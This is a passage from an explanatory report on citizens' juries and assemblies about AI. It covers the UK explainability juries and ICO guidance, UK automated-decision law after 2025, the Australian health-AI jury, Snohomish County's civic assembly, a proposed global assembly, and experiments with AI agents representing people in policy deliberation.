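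To allow for this, suppose that nobody manages to contest an unexplained decision, so all 50 of C's errors stand. A would leave fewer errors standing only if people used its explanations to overturn more than 200 of its 250 mistakes, or 80%. For B the threshold is 100 of 150, or two-thirds. Such rates are impossible for a stroke, where there is no time to appeal, and look optimistic for job applications. On the juries' figures, then, the power to contest mistakes is not enough to justify A. Its justification has to come from the other benefits that jurors named, such as feedback for the individual and evidence about bias.

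### From the verdict to the guidance

The ICO was better placed than most commissioners to use the juries' findings, because it already had guidance to write. In March 2019 it took the findings to three round tables of data scientists, executives and compliance staff, who generally thought the jurors' demands were modest and achievable. Some executives said that organisations blame technical difficulty when the real obstacle to explaining AI decisions is cost. Jurors and policymakers met at a workshop in May.

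In its interim report that June, the ICO said the strongest message was that context matters. Its considerations for deciding what sort of explanation to give closely followed the jurors' reasons. They included how urgent the decision is, whether the person can change the factors behind it and how much room there is for bias. The ICO did not accept the votes as evidence that patients who would forgo the reasoning behind a diagnosis would forgo any explanation, since they might want to know how the system had been tested for safety. It also noted that the jurors had not considered what an explanation should contain, or when to give it.

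Van der Veer and colleagues went further, concluding that a law entitling everyone to an explanation of every AI decision might go against citizens' wishes and interests, and that policymakers should consider separate rules for each domain. Two health cases and two others, all with the same trade-off between accuracy and explainability, are thin evidence for that. They better support the narrower point that a universal rule needs justification, because policymakers can't assume the public backs it.

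The ICO and the Turing Institute released draft guidance on 2 December 2019 and took comments until 24 January, as Bloomberg Law's *U.K. Data Watchdog Releases Draft Guidance on AI Decision-Making* (2019) reported. The final version, the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers. Its opening part, *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, covers types of explanation and contextual factors, both of which the ICO had developed in its response to the juries and round tables. The juries clearly had some influence, but they were not the only source, since the round tables had also stressed context. The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code.

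### The law after 2025

The law behind the guidance has since changed. Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) used to prohibit, with narrow exceptions, fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

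Under Article 22C, an organisation that fully automates a significant decision must give the people affected information about it and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The jurors' preferences varied by sector, but these duties depend on how significant the decision is and whether a human had a meaningful part in it. A hospital that let system C diagnose strokes unaided would probably owe its patients some information about the decision, even though 31 jurors accepted a system that explained nothing. The duties would probably not apply if a doctor actively reviewed each diagnosis before it took effect.

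How much information is enough remains unsettled. The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* explains that the draft treats information about a decision as separate from the general right to be informed, so a standard privacy notice is unlikely to be enough. Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment, a setting in which the 2019 jurors had debated how much to explain to a rejected applicant. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the report found that many employers were probably rejecting or ranking candidates by machine alone without adequately telling them, and that several did not realise or admit this.

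The guidance that the juries informed is still in place. In December 2025 the ICO had it marked as under review because of the Act, but in mid-2026 still listed it among its current advice on AI. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, includes the update on automated decisions but not a new version of the guidance on explanations.

The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The final guidance on automated decisions was due that summer, but on 13 November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's work on the subject as forthcoming. Since 12 May 2026, the regulator has also had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter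 expect the code in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

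## Later juries and assemblies on AI

A regulator was waiting for the 2019 juries' answer. The members of a national jury held in Australia in 2023 were chosen by lottery, unlike those of the British juries, but nobody in government had promised to act on their advice.

### The Australian jury on AI in health care

Researchers at the University of Wollongong ran the jury in March and April 2023, as Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) describe in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* The jurors' charge was to consider under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such panels, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households and received 109 eligible replies, a response rate of 1.8%. An algorithm then picked 31 people to match the population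 by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Two people withdrew and one was replaced, which left 30 jurors. Two of them missed the final meeting because of illness.

A lottery gives every household the same chance of receiving a letter, but with a response rate this low, selection depends mostly on who replies. Carter and colleagues accept that the jurors may have been more civic-minded and more interested in AI than other Australians. Unlike the Manchester health-records juries, this jury had no seats reserved according to attitude, so any lean towards enthusiasts or sceptics went uncorrected.

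The jurors worked online for at least six hours each over 15 days, then met in Sydney for about 18 hours over three days. They watched four short videos online about how AI works in health care, how doctors diagnose disease now, and AI's possible benefits and harms. They sent questions to the four speakers and asked the researchers to fill gaps in the evidence. The speakers, who were co-authors of the study, reviewed drafts of each other's videos. This review would be more likely to catch factual mistakes than a bias they all shared.

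A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors. The final report had 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimous. The most ambitious was a national charter on AI in health care, managed by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors. The jury wanted regulators to approve only systems that perform at least as well as current practice, and developers to disclose each system's training data and flaws. It also wanted health workers to train on a system before using it, and monitoring to be mandatory. It said patients should be able to refuse AI, but also called access to it a universal right of Australians.

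The performance rule would have excluded the fully explainable system in the 2019 scenarios because it was less accurate than a human expert. But the Australian jurors never had to choose between accuracy and openness, so they could ask for both. Some of their unanimity also comes from the general wording of the recommendations. Few people would oppose continual evaluation to ensure that benefits outweigh harms, and the recommendation leaves open how to weigh them. Many of the recommendations covered health care AI in general, although the jurors' evidence was mainly about screening and diagnosis.

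### The organisers' evaluation

*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) used the jury to test a new evaluation method, the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI). The framework turns guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, into 77 items under 14 criteria. Five criteria cover the jury's design: its purpose, framing, outside input, transparency and representativeness. The other nine cover what happened in the jury, including facilitation, range of evidence, quality of reasoning and the jurors' freedom to decide. The evaluation drew on questionnaires at three points, transcripts of over 30 hours of discussion, and the organisers' documents.

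The jury met 67 of the 77 items and failed three. One did not apply, and the other six were survey questions that the team wrote too late to ask. The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and all of them felt the group respected their opinions. Nearly a third said they had too little time, which Frost and colleagues attributed partly to the broad charge, and three jurors thought not everyone had an equal chance to speak. Few of the policymakers responsible for the subject took part, and neither the evaluation nor the earlier paper reports that any health authority adopted a recommendation.

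All three failures concerned the organisers' influence. The organisers did not publish the names of the experts who advised on the design, tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, or publish those people's conflicts of interest. The questions that came too late include whether the charge was biased, whether facilitators pushed jurors towards a conclusion and whether the evidence left out anything important. So the evaluation has the least evidence on the organisers' influence, where it found the clearest faults.

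The score of 67 is also generous. The team counted the item on having enough time as met, although a third of jurors disagreed. It recorded only the one or two best examples per item from the transcripts, so a single good exchange could be enough to show that jurors considered each other's views. Of the four scorers, one had been the jury's lead moderator and two had helped to plan and moderate it. The fourth was invited to give an independent view but works at the same research centre. The team deserves credit for publishing its own failures, and it recommends that future juries have an independent evaluator in the room.

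### Snohomish County's civic assembly

Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 people and is part of the Seattle metropolitan area, held a "civic assembly" on its own use of AI over three weekends in May and June 2026. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), reporting by two local broadcasters helped prompt the assembly. In 2025 they had used public records to show how city officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council passed a resolution supporting the assembly, five foundations funded it, and a non-profit called Civic Genius ran the meetings.

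Forty residents were selected for Snohomish County's civic assembly on AI, after Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers. Only 32 came on the first day and 29 finished, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with a company whose chief executive was one of the witnesses. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both say that 40 took part. The assembly was the size of a citizens' jury. The loss of 11 members is a problem because the remaining 29 may not have matched the county even if the original 40 did. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, and free childcare. The Australians received 1,015 Australian dollars for at least 24 hours, but no childcare.

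On the first weekend, members heard from academics, technology executives and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Several were surprised by how many there were. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, including one in which a caller with a heart attack reaches an AI operator that fails to recognise the emergency. This probably helped members imagine how such systems could affect them, but a scene written to show a failure is not neutral evidence of how often such failures happen.

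On the last weekend, members voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80% support. They approved 35 of more than 50. The main ones would have the county:

- let humans make all final decisions;
- tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, or when staff have used AI to answer their emails;
- have an employee check any automated outcome that harms a resident, and offer an appeal;
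- audit each system, more or less often depending on its risk;
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks;
- set up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

One proposal that failed, with 79% support, was that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, and one more would have carried it. A screen showed the running totals during the voting, so members could see how others were leaning before they chose. With margins this thin, it would have been safer to hide the totals until everyone had voted.

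The charge was less open than the Australian one. In its announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the National Civic League said members would consider how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. This assumes that the county should use it. One member who had hoped to stop all use told KNKX she now understood that this was "completely not an option". The assembly's only unanimous recommendation partly reopened the question of whether to use AI, since it would allow AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

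Some members also wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, and one called the facilitators "very dismissive" of the subject. A few wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators agreed to attach as an appendix. Civic Genius replied that it had to keep to what the county controls. That is a fair reason for a narrow charge, but members are more likely to accept the limit if they hear the reason before they start.

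No county employee gave evidence, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nate Nehring, a councilmember who sponsored the resolution, had recommended sending some. Keeping them away seems like the wrong safeguard, because members wrote rules for people they could not question. The organisers could have called employees as witnesses and told members that the employees had a stake in the outcome. The evaluation plan had a similar weakness to the Australian one, because FIDE North America was to advise on the design and then assess the process.

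The council had promised only to receive the recommendations formally, whereas newDemocracy treats a promise to respond as the minimum. In July it recognised the assembly's work, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Jared Mead, the resolution's other sponsor, hopes to pass as many recommendations as possible but doubts that the council can adopt them all. He told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that he would be disappointed if his colleagues simply filed them away. New America's announcement of an event on 2 November lists both sponsors as speakers but mentions no county law based on the recommendations.

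### Where the panels agree

Carter and colleagues compare their jury with two earlier British panels, which had broader charges.

| Panel | Members | Length | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales, 2018 | 29 | 4 days | When automated decisions are appropriate |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, Bristol and Manchester, 2020 | 50 | 60 hours over nine months | Acceptable uses of biometric technology, such as face recognition |
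| Australia, 2023 | 30 (28 at the end) | At least 24 hours over 18 days | AI to detect or diagnose disease |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 selected (29 at the end) | About 40 hours over three weekends | The county's use of AI |

All four panels wanted independent oversight and regular audits, and none asked for a general ban. The Australians treated access to AI as a right, while the Snohomish County assembly wanted AI shown to be the best option before it was used. The assembly also wanted a human to make every final decision, a rule that does not appear in the Australian recommendations. The panels' different subjects may explain this, since the 2019 jurors were also more willing to trust AI in medicine than elsewhere. But the two panels also met in different countries, three years apart, with different charges.

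The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule requiring 80% support excludes proposals that members still dispute. In Snohomish County, one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a 5% limit. A county buying software needs guidance on questions like this more than it needs a general endorsement of audits.

Governments have also been slow to respond to other kinds of public input on AI. Aaronson and Moreno's *Lost in Translation* (2025) studied open consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, which drew 510, 73 and 326 comments respectively, and found little sign that officials had responded to the comments. Juries involve a broader mix of people than these consultations did. Academics sent more than half of the comments in Colombia, and individuals sent only 36% of the published comments in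 Australia.

### Proposals for a global assembly

A county can set rules for its own software but has no say in how fast companies develop the most powerful models. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that a global citizens' assembly could help slow that development. They wrote it shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the pace should slow. Landemore and Tang think the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that doing so would give the other the advantage.

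They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for the hare only out of fear that someone else will leave first. The stag represents a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

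Trust matters so much in this game because a hunter who waits for the stag gets nothing unless all the others stay too. Suppose a share of the stag is worth S and a hare is worth H. If each of the other n − 1 hunters independently stays with probability p, staying is the better choice when pⁿ⁻¹ × S is greater than H. If a share of the stag is worth twice as much as a hare, two governments each need to be only a little over 50% confident that the other will stay. With five companies, each must be about 84% confident in every one of the other four.

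To create that confidence, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators close access to their systems. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

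Such an assembly could not force anyone to do anything. Landemore and Tang reply that a stag hunt needs assurance rather than coercion, because players who trust each other already want to cooperate. Their reply holds only if they are right about what the players want. A government that believes it can win the race safely, and values winning above a shared slowdown, would have a reason to speed up if it had proof that its rival had slowed down. Landemore and Tang argue that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their case depends on Washington and Beijing believing this, and a trustworthy witness would not be enough to convince them.

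Independence from companies and governments would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the members could not inspect a model themselves. They would depend on evaluators, whose access to the models is controlled by the companies. Choosing the other witnesses would also be difficult. Even the Australian organisers, with much less at stake, failed to disclose who had chosen the evidence.

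Selecting members for a global assembly would be harder still. The Australian jury had a national address list and worked in one language, yet it got fewer than two eligible replies per hundred letters. If a global assembly of 100 people allotted seats by population, the United States would have about four members and China about 17. That is fair to humanity as a whole, but American officials might not find the assembly credible. They might also doubt that members from China could speak freely.

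Slowness is a more manageable problem. The Australian jury went from invitations to recommendations in about two months, and its results appeared in a journal 13 months later. Snohomish County took most of a year to get from the council's resolution to a vote. Most of the delay comes before and after the deliberation, so a standing assembly with a fixed date for replies could be much faster.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make global deliberation and local community assemblies central to international AI governance. In July 2026 it launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it scheduled workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold assemblies. Local assemblies avoid much of the difficulty of selecting participants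 worldwide, but their results would be hard to combine. Even the two matched Manchester health-records juries voted differently, and community assemblies would vary far more. Their advice would also go to a forum where governments talk, so some government would still have to take it up.

### AI agents as representatives

Another way to widen public input is to have software deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. An agent can attend far more meetings than the person it represents. It could also discuss confidential company information, although the person would then struggle to check what it had agreed to.

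In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. In one, an agent represented them; in another, they joined the discussion themselves; and in the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, they rated taking part directly 7.6, the agent 6.9 and the single system 6.1. They rated the agent process about as fair as taking part themselves.

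Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, based on a questionnaire after each process. By the same calculation, the figure was 58% when participants compared the three processes side by side, and 40% in ratings they gave along the way. In direct participation, one person talked with four AI agents, so the experiment did not compare agents with a citizens' jury or any other human group. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to an agent.

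The agents also raise a fairness problem familiar from juries. In 5,947 simulated discussions, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those built on one company's model. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but have not tested this. Four-fifths of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

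Agents may also be too agreeable. In an earlier test, 1,000 groups of agents wrote policies on governing swarms of AI systems, and every group reached agreement at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to dividing a budget because it forced the agents to disagree. People represented by an agent also miss the discussion, so they have less chance than jurors to change their minds. Participants' own budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. The difference is small, and some of the movement in both cases may have occurred because people answered slightly differently the second time. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them.
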